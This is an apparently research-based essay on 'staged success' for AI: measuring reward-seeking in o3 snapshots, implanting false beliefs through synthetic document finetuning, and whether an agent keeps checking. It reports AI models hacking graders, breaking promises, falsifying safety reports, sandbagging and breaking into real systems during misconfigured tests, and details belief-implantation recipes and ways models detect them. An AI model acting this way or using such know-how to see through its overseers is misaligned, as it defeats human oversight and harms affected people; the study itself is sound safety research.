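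So the researchers set the preferences against each other. They train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then count how often each copy writes comprehensions:

gap = (rate when the grader likes them and users don't) − (rate when users like them and the grader doesn't)

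The gap is zero if a model ignores both parties, negative if it sides with users, and positive if it sides with the grader. Any general push towards comprehensions from reading so much about them affects both copies, so it largely cancels out.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it made the user-pleasing model look slightly more loyal to the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model.

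They then measured four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early snapshots to the late ones. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the snapshots had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

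A further test measured honesty instead of coding style. The model needs a certain tool to finish a programming task, but to get access to the tool it must promise a supervisor never to use it. After reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, the late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time. With those preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The early snapshot broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late snapshot's rate before reading any documents was close to 87%, so it already behaved much as if the grader rewarded finishing the task. Another honesty test, about falsifying safety reports for an airline, showed the same pattern.

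This is stronger evidence that a model wants the score than any amount of cheating, because it shows the model's behaviour changing with its beliefs about what earns reward. It also weakens Turner's case, because the late snapshot had learned more than a set of coding habits. A habit wouldn't reverse when the model received new information about the grader.

Models that have learned to cheat differ in how far their behaviour goes beyond the habit they learned. Højmark and Scheurer's team also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they passed by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* similarly reports that a tendency to hack carries over to new coding problems much more readily in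 the gpt-oss models than in Qwen 3.

Earlier training against cheating doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded the smaller gpt-oss-20b for hacking coding tasks, and its hacking rate on one set of unfamiliar coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. They had first trained other copies to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, and those copies also learned to hack. On short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note that earns points for words like "grateful", the copies with the rule still hacked less than the one without it.

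### How common is wanting the score?

Models commonly fool their graders. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that older systems mostly stumbled on their exploits, while recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then act on that reasoning. Højmark and colleagues found such reasoning in about 30% of transcripts from the o3 snapshots, and final actions aimed at the grader in about 40%, though on tasks designed to elicit this behavior. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader. Awareness of a grader is much weaker than wanting its approval, since a model can think about the grader and then ignore it.

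Few of these results come close to Turner's test, because a model that breaks its promise still finishes the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the o3 study, includes a small example that comes closer. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt shows a grader that rewards even ones. The late snapshot reasons about the grader and answers 4. Nishimura-Gasparian's team ran a similar test at scale, telling models that a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question would score best. This was among the settings that models gamed most. In both cases, though, the model might have read the scoring information as a sort of instruction.

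The evidence so far supports a position between the two sides of the debate. Reinforcement learning seems able to make a model pursue what its grader rewards, sometimes over what its developers want. But the clearest case comes from a single training run that used mostly short programming tasks and no safety training. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with context, so a model might pursue a high grade when it writes code and mostly ignore it in conversation. Pacification by signal alone would require a model that pursues its score and little else, and nobody has shown that a widely used model does this.

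A model may also want a high score only as a means, such as to keep its developers from retraining it or to get them to give it more influence later. The contrastive method can't distinguish this from wanting the score for its own sake, because both kinds of model change their behaviour when they learn what the grader rewards. If both were simply given a full score, the model that wants the score for its own sake would have what it wanted, while the other would go on pursuing whatever it needed the score for. Experiments that openly promise a model its full score test more directly whether a signal can satisfy it.

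## Making an AI believe something false

A guaranteed full score can satisfy only an AI that wants the score. An AI that wants the car to be red has to believe that the car is red, so unless people paint it, they have to give the AI a false belief and keep it from learning the truth. Researchers have worked on giving language models false beliefs for other purposes, such as seeing how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or replacing what it knows about dangerous subjects with plausible errors. Their results are still useful evidence on whether people could make an AI believe that it has succeeded.

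The easiest method to try is to put a false statement, such as "the car is red", in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. A model will often act as if such a statement is true without believing it. Staged success needs an AI that would still believe the car was red after someone removed the statement from the prompt.

### Writing a belief into a model

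Højmark and colleagues' study of o3 used synthetic document finetuning to teach models what their graders liked. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, give a full recipe for the method and test how deep the resulting beliefs go. If the painting company wanted to convince a language model that a certain blue car was red, it would take four steps:

1. Somebody writes a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the false claim is true. It might cover when the body shop painted the car, who collected it and why older photographs show it in blue.
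2. A second language model lists kinds of document that could exist in that world, such as invoices, local news stories and forum posts. It thinks up particular documents of each kind, writes them, then criticises and revises them.
3. The company puts a short tag at the start of every document and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. It trains the first model to predict the text of the whole collection, much as the model originally learned from the internet, but leaves the tags out of what the model has to predict.

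The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up its new fact in conversations that have little to do with it, which it does when trained without them. The model still learns the fact, but it mostly learns to volunteer it only after the tag, which ordinary users never type.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Writing them with a small Claude model cost about $80. Belief usually set in after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed the most. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) starts from 11 key facts, with 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, which makes 33,000 ideas. Its pipeline then turns each idea into one to ten documents.

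Variety in the training documents affects how widely the model uses the fact. When Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of a single text, the model answered direct questions just as well, but the claim had less influence on the rest of its reasoning. It is hard to get varied documents from a language model. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their generated documents.

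The documents don't have to look real. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The model easily spotted the notice when asked whether such documents were trustworthy. Training on them still implanted plausible claims almost as well as without the notice, though absurd claims were implanted less well. Having the model first read 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the method made no difference. The model did not come to believe a claim, however, when it was trained on sample chats in which an instruction told it to *pretend* that the claim was true. It learned to act as if the claim were true, and stopped when the researchers removed the instruction.

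This lets people with access to an AI's training deceive it in a way that someone faking a camera feed can't. Hibbard's agent checks each picture against its record of what could have caused that picture, so it can discount one that is probably fake. Finetuning changes the model directly, and Slocum and colleagues' model apparently didn't discount a document even when the first line gave it good reason to.

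### Three tests of a belief

A model that answers "red" when asked about the car may have learned to give that answer without believing it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call belief depth, using 24 false claims implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model is old by current standards and far from the strongest.

They first tested whether a belief spreads to related questions. One false claim they used is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believes this should use the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. It should also give different answers about safety rules in bakery kitchens and about a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out differently.

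Next they challenged the beliefs. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, then told the model that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. It still answered that the amendment had passed. Asked to find the error in a text making the same claim, it questioned a detail about a six-week ban but not the result of the vote. In a debate against a second AI, it defended the result by citing high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the invented documents.

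The third measure uses the model's activations, the large sets of numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the sentence is true or false. If a probe trained on ordinary facts classifies an implanted falsehood as true, the model represents the falsehood much as it represents its real knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues compared finetuning with two methods that need fewer resources. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and kept the best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which finds where a model stores an association, such as the one between cakes and 350°F, and overwrites it. Editing did poorly throughout. It often changed one consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief, partly because it works on single short facts and the researchers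 wanted to implant whole stories. Prompting worked about as well as finetuning on related questions, and the ordinary probes also failed to detect that the prompted claims were false. But the belief did not hold up under challenge: the prompted model correctly reported that the Kansas amendment had failed when it was told to answer from common sense.

Finetuning did well on all three measures, but not for every kind of claim.

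| Kind of false claim | Example | How finetuned beliefs of this kind fared |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Even purpose-built probes couldn't tell them from true ones |
| An event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly survived challenge; purpose-built probes missed three of five |
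| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly survived challenge, but purpose-built probes found them |
| A claim against basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny |

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to separate true statements from false ones, including implanted ones. A probe that succeeds shows that the implanted falsehood differs in some way from a truth, but the difference might come from a quirk of the documents rather than from disbelief. The gravity claim failed. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it recognised the error when the researchers asked it to criticise a text stating that law.

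The best predictor of success was the probability the unmodified model already assigned to the false answer. On most tests, this probability accounted for around 60% of the variation in success between claims.

Finetuning is well suited to convincing an AI that a car is red, because a body shop painting the car last week is a recent, ordinary event that nothing in the AI's training contradicts. Many of the goals people worry about are much bigger, such as ending all disease or filling the solar system with factories. An AI with one of these goals would have to believe that this had happened, and almost everything else it knows would be evidence against it. Finetuning is therefore most reliable for the AIs whose goals would be easiest to actually achieve.

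More intelligence did not obviously help the models recognize that their beliefs were false. Across several families of open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), larger models held the false beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones. Letting a reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference, and a model changed its mind while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues point out that nobody had trained these models to question their deep beliefs, and that future training might.

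### Telling belief from pretence

A model can score well on all of these measures by pretending to believe a claim. When Slocum and colleagues instructed a model to pretend that a false claim was true, it scored well on direct questions, but did worse once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. In another test, where the false answer would harm someone, the pretending model gave it up much more often than the finetuned one did, at least for subtle errors and false past events. If a model acts on a claim even when this conflicts with something else it cares about, it is less likely to be pretending.

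The distinction becomes harder to draw when researchers train for the appearance of belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted a model that would believe whatever claim they put in a special slot in its prompt. Such a model would suit a staged success that needs constant upkeep, because people could update its beliefs every morning without retraining it. They finetuned an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false claims, putting each document's claim in the slot before it, and then tested the model on claims that weren't in those documents.

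They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The beliefs held up less well under challenge than those from ordinary finetuning. Claims about events after the model's training data ends are the easiest to implant with a dedicated training run, but this method worked less well on them. Since the model knew nothing about the events, it tended to attribute the claims to the prompt.

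Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the claim without citing the prompt. The model cited the prompt less often, but as they acknowledge, the training may have taught it only to keep quiet about where the claim came from. They checked for hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, a technique that translates a model's internal activity into the words that activity makes the model more likely to say. When the original model processed a false claim, the lens showed words like "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, these words showed up no more for a false claim in the slot than for a true one. This is evidence that the trained model believed the false claim, or at least that it didn't silently disbelieve it.

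For claims about the model's own situation, they measured behaviour but drew no conclusions about belief. A model might act as though a test were real because it believes the test is real or because it is just going along with it. Pacifying an AI would often require beliefs of this sort, such as that its work is finished or that nobody is staging its situation.

### Effects on other beliefs

Changing one of a model's beliefs usually changes others, which is partly the aim. A model that thinks the car has been painted red should also expect an invoice from the body shop. Slocum and colleagues found that their false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

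Finetuning a model on a false claim can also cause damage that doesn't follow from the claim. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various items, including Hogwarts and an invented mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. They subtracted the average probability of "real" for the fictional items from the average for the real ones, so a perfect score is 1 and blind guessing gives 0. Models finetuned on a single false claim lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones. The model trained on thousands of claims, each tied to the slot, kept most of it. Finetuning an AI to believe in one fictitious paint job may therefore make it worse at recognising fiction in general. Højmark and Scheurer saw cruder side effects, including responses that trailed off into gibberish. This happened in 2% to 10% of cases for one open model and almost never for another.

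Finetuning also leaves traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations on the first few words of random, unrelated text before and after finetuning. Amplifying the difference makes the model write text resembling the documents it was finetuned on. An AI investigator with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the finetuning than investigators that could only question the model. The method needs a copy of the model from before the finetuning, which a pacified AI might not have. If it got one, it might find out from its own activations that somebody had taught it about a red car.

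### From answers to actions

Staged success works only if the false belief changes what the AI does. If an AI's goal is to make a car red, asking it what color the car is isn't a sufficient test, because it could answer "red" and then go back to ordering paint.

The evidence on this is mixed. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes models finetuned on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnosis. The documents shifted the models' attitudes when questions were directly about these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on later tasks. In a separate experiment, training models on conversations in which people expressed liberal or conservative opinions did affect their results on a later task that measured gender bias. The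 researchers conclude that stated preferences carry over into action more readily than facts learned from documents.

Højmark and Scheurer report the same difficulty in practice. Their models could often recall an implanted fact when asked but didn't recall it during a task, so it didn't affect what they did. A document stating that EU regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect when a model reorganises a TypeScript program. Documents about EU rules for reorganising TypeScript programs worked better. The surest way to make a model recall a fact in a particular situation is to write documents about that situation.

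This is a serious problem for pacification. The company can write documents in which someone considers ordering red paint and remembers that the car is already red, but it can't do this for plans it hasn't thought of, which are the ones it has most reason to fear. One reply is that an AI actively pursuing a red car would presumably keep checking whether the car is red, so the belief would come up without such documents. That is plausible for an AI that plans by comparing the world with its goal, but less so for one that has partly turned the pursuit into habit, like a model that keeps ordering paint because doing so was rewarded in training.

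Other experiments show that implanted beliefs can change behaviour a great deal. In the o3 study, documents about the grader's preferences largely determined whether the late snapshot kept its promise. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports a similar effect from a belief about oversight. Across six versions of a scenario that differed from the one in the training documents, the rate of sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test than one could) rose from 47% to 86%. In a plain control condition, the model never sandbagged before or after training, so the training hadn't simply made it perform worse in general.

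The difference may arise because beliefs about graders and overseers directly affect what a model should do to get what it wants, while an unfavourable view of the gig economy gives it little reason to do an unrelated task differently. If so, believing that its goal is complete should also affect what an AI does. But the successful experiments all changed *how* a model went about a task. None implanted the belief that a goal was already achieved and then measured whether the model stopped pursuing it.

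Making a belief more active also makes it easier for the model to detect. To get models to use what they had learned, Højmark and Scheurer dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the ordinary web pages. Slocum and colleagues had added these partly because models trained without them could sometimes name the false claim when told that someone had implanted one. Models trained with both almost never could. An AI that constantly thinks about its red car is more likely to stay away from the paint shop, but also more likely to notice that it thinks about the car suspiciously often.

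### Keeping up the staging

Even a deeply implanted belief can weaken when a model encounters evidence against it. Arguments seldom dislodged the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted, but documents describing the truth did. In one test, a model acting as an agent ran a web search that returned a detailed account of the truth, and its belief in the false claim dropped substantially. When the search instead returned a detailed account of the false version to an unmodified model, that model tended to accept it, even though it had known the truth. Of the ways they tried of presenting evidence, a web page had the strongest effect and a system prompt the weakest.

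So these models were strongly influenced by whatever authoritative text they had just read. A forged report from the body shop might briefly convince such a model without any finetuning, and a genuine report might just as quickly undo a belief that took much effort to implant. Slocum and colleagues advise anyone using the method on deployed systems to keep them from encountering detailed evidence against the implanted claim. That is hard to do with an AI that browses the web or answers email, as most useful ones do.

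The AI may also suspect that the situation is staged. Safety researchers often stage situations for models, and the models sometimes notice. A model that notices may behave well only until the test is over, which is one of Sutradhar and Roger's reasons for wanting to implant beliefs. They tried to use their special slot to raise or lower a model's awareness that it was being tested, but in these early trials the slot did not clearly work better than an ordinary prompt. The small models they used often acted as if they believed the scenarios anyway.

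Stronger models may be suspicious without saying so. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, sometimes showed internal signs of thinking about a grader that its written reasoning never mentioned. People who stage a success therefore can't assume that a silent AI is convinced. An AI that suspects a trick may also have a reason to check the car.

### When a false belief holds

By contrast, several Claude models in the summer of 2026 weren't suspicious enough of what people had told them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model reached the internet during a test of its hacking skills and broke into the real systems of three organisations. A fourth case emerged in September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, and a wider search of 481 million found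 no others.

The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but this was false because someone had misconfigured the test. In its September assessment of all four cases, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. It has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access for an independent investigation.

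Nobody had intended to deceive these models, but the result resembles a successful staged world. They started with a false belief about their situation, found evidence against it and carried on as before. This can happen even to a careful reasoner. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, because the testers told it so and tests usually are simulated. It then finds something that would be ten times as likely on the real internet, such as a company's website with years of ordinary updates. The odds in favour of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1, so the model should still be about 91% sure that it is in one.

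The remaining 9% should have mattered, because a one-in-eleven chance of breaking into a real company is a good reason to stop and ask. The models were therefore incautious as well as mistaken, and a model may act recklessly even without the false belief. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. The models in all these tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released systems.

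The incidents suggest that a false belief may last longest when it lets an AI continue what it is already doing. The models had little reason to question "None of this is real" because it removed an obstacle to their task. An AI that wants a red car would have more reason to question "The car is already red", since accepting it would mean giving up the task, and the AI would lose a lot if it was wrong. The models' readiness to believe they were in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that they would as easily believe they had succeeded.

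The incidents also show that a successful deception can do harm. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributes the change to the uncertainty these incidents created. A company that builds a fake world for its AI has to leave some real things in it, such as the computers the AI runs on and the people who look after them. If the AI discovers that the car is fake but can't tell what else is, it may treat the computers and people as fake too.

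## Whether an AI that believes it has succeeded keeps checking

Suppose the staging works and the AI now believes that the car is red. The second premise is that this belief makes the AI stop pursuing its goal. That is true by definition for one well-known design of artificial agent, but an ideal expected-utility agent may keep checking as long as checking takes few resources.

### Goals that end with a belief

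Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), set out to specify when an artificial agent may drop a goal. If it drops goals too easily it finishes nothing, and if it never drops them it will keep repainting a car that is already red. Their answer was the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, give the formal definition. Applied to the car, it says that an AI has a persistent goal of making the car red if

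- it has chosen a future in which the car becomes red,
- it believes that the car is not red now, and
- it will keep to that choice at least until it believes either that the car is red or that the car never will be.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent like this fanatically committed. They contrast it with a milder kind that may also drop its goal for another specified reason, such as learning that the owner has sold the car.

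Although this agent is fanatical, it would be easy to pacify, because whether it keeps or drops its goal depends only on what it believes. It would drop the goal after seeing a convincing fake, just as it would if the car had really been painted. Belief in this logic is also all or nothing, since the agent believes a statement only if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Once it believes the car is red, it has no doubt left for a check to remove.

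*A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a machine programmed to stop at a certain level of confidence only has to reach that level, not know that it has reached it. This is a reply to the concern that such a machine would first have to make sure it was convinced, then make sure of that, and so on.

One of Cohen and Levesque's theorems links persistent goals to eventual success, but it assumes that the agent is "competent" about the goal, meaning that whenever it believes the goal achieved, it is right. Deceiving the agent with a staged success, a case they did not have in mind, deliberately breaks that assumption. The agent still drops the goal, even though it has not been achieved.

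Under this definition, people could also end the goal by convincing the AI that success is impossible, for example by showing it a crushed car. For very large goals, this might be easier than convincing the AI that it has succeeded. An AI that wants to end all disease would see evidence everywhere that it hadn't succeeded, but it might accept that the job can't be done. However, it could later think of a way to do it. Creel and colleagues show that an agent that knows its attempt failed keeps its goal as long as it thinks success is still possible, and will be inclined to try again.

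Singh pointed out in 1992 that, under the original theory, an agent couldn't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal requires believing that the thing is not yet done, and the agent has just done it. Taken literally, the theory implies that the AI couldn't deliberately look at the car twice in a row. Creel and colleagues fix this problem by tying each action to a result, as when a lumberjack intends each chop to cut deeper than the last. A second look at the car would then need a purpose that the first look didn't serve.

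### Why an ideal agent looks

An expected-utility agent has a reason to keep checking whenever it has some doubt left. If its goal is to paint a car red, its utility depends on the car's actual color and not on its confidence. When it is 99% sure that the car is red, it still sees a 1% chance of getting no utility, so it values anything that makes that chance smaller.

A theorem from 1967 makes this precise. The statistician I. J. Good was answering a puzzle of A. J. Ayer's about why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. A horse may have one chance of winning given only the name of its jockey and another given everything known about the race, and each figure is correct for the evidence it uses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's reply. If a rational agent can make an observation for free before choosing what to do, then looking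 first has an expected utility at least as high as choosing straight away. (Others had got there earlier. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note that lay unpublished in Cambridge, and Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.)

The proof is short. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the utility the agent expects from act *j* if the observation turns out to have result *k*, multiplied by the probability of that result. An agent that doesn't look has to choose one act for every result, and the best it can do is

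max over *j* of [ sum over *k* of *f*(*j*, *k*) ]

An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result separately:

sum over *k* of [ max over *j* of *f*(*j*, *k*) ]

The second figure can't be lower than the first, because the agent that looks could ignore what it saw and do the same thing every time. The second figure is higher unless one act is best whatever the result, in which case the evidence can't change the agent's choice and has no value to it.

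Ahmed and Salow list the theorem's assumptions in *Don't Look Now*. Looking must be free, meaning that the agent gives up nothing that matters to it, including money, time and other opportunities. Looking must not affect what the agent's success depends on, so scraping off some paint to test it wouldn't qualify. The agent must maximise expected utility and update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. The evidence doesn't have to be reliable. A gambler does at least as well, on average, by listening to a racing tip as by ignoring it, provided he has some opinion about how often the tipster is right. An AI that suspects a trick would have reason to listen even to a dubious informant.

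### Agents that would rather not know

Anyone hoping to build an AI that doesn't check might look for exceptions to the theorem. Ahmed and Salow describe two.

In their first case, somebody glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. The glance narrows the direction to three adjacent ones, with the true one in the middle. If the hand points to 53, the remaining possibilities are 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. The evidence therefore favours "even" whenever the truth is odd, and "odd" whenever it is even. Someone who looks before betting on odd or even will bet wrong every time, and can work this out in advance. Good's proof doesn't apply because it assumes that the things one might learn never overlap.

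The second case involves a common attitude to risk. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences. Ahmed and Salow show that a person with both would do better, by their own standards, to make at least one of these two choices without first learning part of the result.

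Neither exception helps pacification much. The clock misleads because the right bet changes with each small movement of the hand, but an AI that glances at the car can tell red from blue even if it can't tell two shades of red apart. The second exception requires at least three different prizes, and an AI that only wants the car to become red has just two outcomes to consider. Whatever its attitude to risk, it should prefer the option with the better chance of red.

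Agents with imprecise beliefs are a more realistic exception to Good's theorem. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem doesn't carry over to them under existing theories of how such agents should choose. An AI might well have no exact figure for how likely people are to fake a paint job. But the result means only that such an agent might sometimes turn down free evidence, and people staging a success would need it to turn down the evidence that exposes them.

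Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, also proves a version of the theorem for uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of the car at dusk. Wheeler reports the traditional view that supposed exceptions to the principle involve a hidden disadvantage to learning. On that view, people who want an AI to stop looking have to give it some disadvantage from looking.

### What a check is worth

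How much the cost has to be depends on how much the AI expects to gain. Suppose it assigns 1 to a red car and 0 to any other colour, and is 99% sure that the car is red. It can run a check that catches 95% of failures and never raises a false alarm. It can put right 90% of the failures that it catches and none of those it misses. The first check is then worth

0.01 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.00855

or a little under 1% of the value of a red car. If the check finds nothing wrong, the AI's doubt falls to

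(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0005

so a second, equally good check is worth about 0.0005 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.00043.

The figures change a great deal if the AI expects tricks. If it thinks that people have staged one success report in five, its doubt is 20%, and the first check is worth 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.171.

| Check (all earlier ones found nothing wrong) | Worth if doubt starts at 1% | Worth if doubt starts at 20% |
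|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00855 | 0.171 |
| Second | 0.00043 | 0.0106 |
| Third | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

The suspicious AI has more to gain from its second check than the trusting AI has from its first. Since some models already show signs of suspecting staged situations, the right-hand column may be more relevant. In both columns, the value falls roughly twentyfold with each check. For the trusting AI, all possible checks together are worth at most 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, and the first provides 95% of that.

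The 90% in these sums matters as much as the doubt. If the AI could not repair a failure, a check would be useless to it, because no result could change what it did next. People might therefore discourage checking by putting red paint and body shops out of its reach. Convincing the AI that the car can never be red would work for the same reason, but an expected-utility agent would have to be completely certain, since even a small chance of finding paint would give it a small reason to check.

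The sums also assume that the AI has to find a fault before it can fix it. If it doesn't have to, it may skip the check and order another coat of paint. One commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* makes this point about a machine told to make 32 paperclips, arguing that it would probably just make more than 32. Ahmed and Salow describe a subtler way to act without looking, in which a gambler who can't tell what a coin is made of programs a computer to detect the material and bet accordingly. An AI could similarly pay a garage to respray the car with the right number plate if it comes in blue. The AI would never learn whether the car had been blue, and an observer might take it for a contented AI that had stopped checking.

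### Looking again through the same camera

All the figures in the table assume that each new check has its own 95% chance of catching a failure, however many earlier checks have missed it. Checks through a faked camera feed aren't like that, because a perfect fake looks the same as a real paint job every time. An AI that starts with a 20% suspicion of fakery still has one after the second look:

(0.20 × 1) / (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.20

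The AI would be just as suspicious after a thousand looks. Extra looks are worthless to it because it already knows what they will show.

The suspicious AI therefore has a reason to want a separate source of evidence that the same people are unlikely to control. It might ask a neighbour, buy a stranger's photograph of the street or send a robot with its own camera. Even a source with only a 5% chance of exposing a fake would be worth 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.009 to it, slightly more than the trusting AI gains from its excellent first check.

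Each of these weak checks adds to the risk that the staging will be exposed. If each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten will (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The people doing the staging also have to prepare for every source before they know which ones the AI will choose.

Synthetic document finetuning avoids part of this problem by lowering the AI's doubt directly. An AI that thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance it has failed has a hundred-thousandth as much reason to check as one that thinks the chance is 10%. But detailed evidence could still weaken beliefs implanted this way, so the finetuned models were evidently not certain in the sense the theory requires.

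### An AI that is never certain

Even a small reason to keep checking may keep an AI busy indefinitely. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* quotes a 2012 argument for this by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use spare resources to test whether it had made them correctly. It could then test again, and acquire more resources for further tests. Each test would be less useful than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter from Bostrom's later book, gives a version with ten paperclips, in which the agent always values becoming more certain over stopping.

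Yudkowsky and Soares argue against pacification in the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They write that if an AI has even one goal it is never certain it has accomplished, it will prefer that the universe's resources go towards raising its confidence.

The argument is stronger than the shrinking numbers in the table suggest. Let *d* be the AI's doubt, and let *F* be the chance that some plan would find and repair a failure if there were one. For an AI that wants the car to become red just once, the expected utility of the plan is

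(1 − *d*) × 1 + *d* × *F*

The first part is the same for every plan, since nothing the AI does now can undo a past success. The best plan is therefore the one with the highest *F*, whatever the value of *d*. An AI with a one-in-a-billion doubt ranks its plans as it would if it knew the car was blue. If nothing else matters to it, a more convincing deception doesn't make it any calmer unless the deception removes all doubt. As one commenter on the post notes, no finite amount of evidence can take an ideal reasoner from partial confidence to certainty.

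Another commenter proposes the simplest remedy, which is to attach a cost to the AI's use of resources. Let *c* be the cost of a plan, in the same units as the value of the red car. The plan is now worth carrying out only if *d* × *F* is greater than *c*. Believed success then starts to matter, because a lower *d* rules out more plans. Bostrom's passage allows for this by describing what the agent could do "if there were no relevant cost", which is the same restriction as the word "free" in Good's theorem.

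With a penalty of 0.001 per check, the trusting AI in the table stops after one check and the suspicious one after two. If the penalty is a hundred times smaller, they stop after three and four. On these figures, even a large reduction in the penalty adds only two checks for each AI, far too few to use up the universe's resources.

### How cheap checking can get

The disagreement is therefore about what a very capable AI would lose by checking. Using up electricity and steel isn't in itself a loss to an AI that cares only about a car. It becomes a loss if the AI has another use for them, if its designers have given it a dislike of using them, or if getting them endangers the goal.

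An AI that wants the car to stay red could lose what it wants if people react badly to its checks. It wouldn't accept even a one-in-ten-thousand risk of losing the car for a third check worth 0.00002. An AI that wants the car to become red only once doesn't face this risk, so it is harder to restrain in this respect, even though its goal seemed the easiest to complete.

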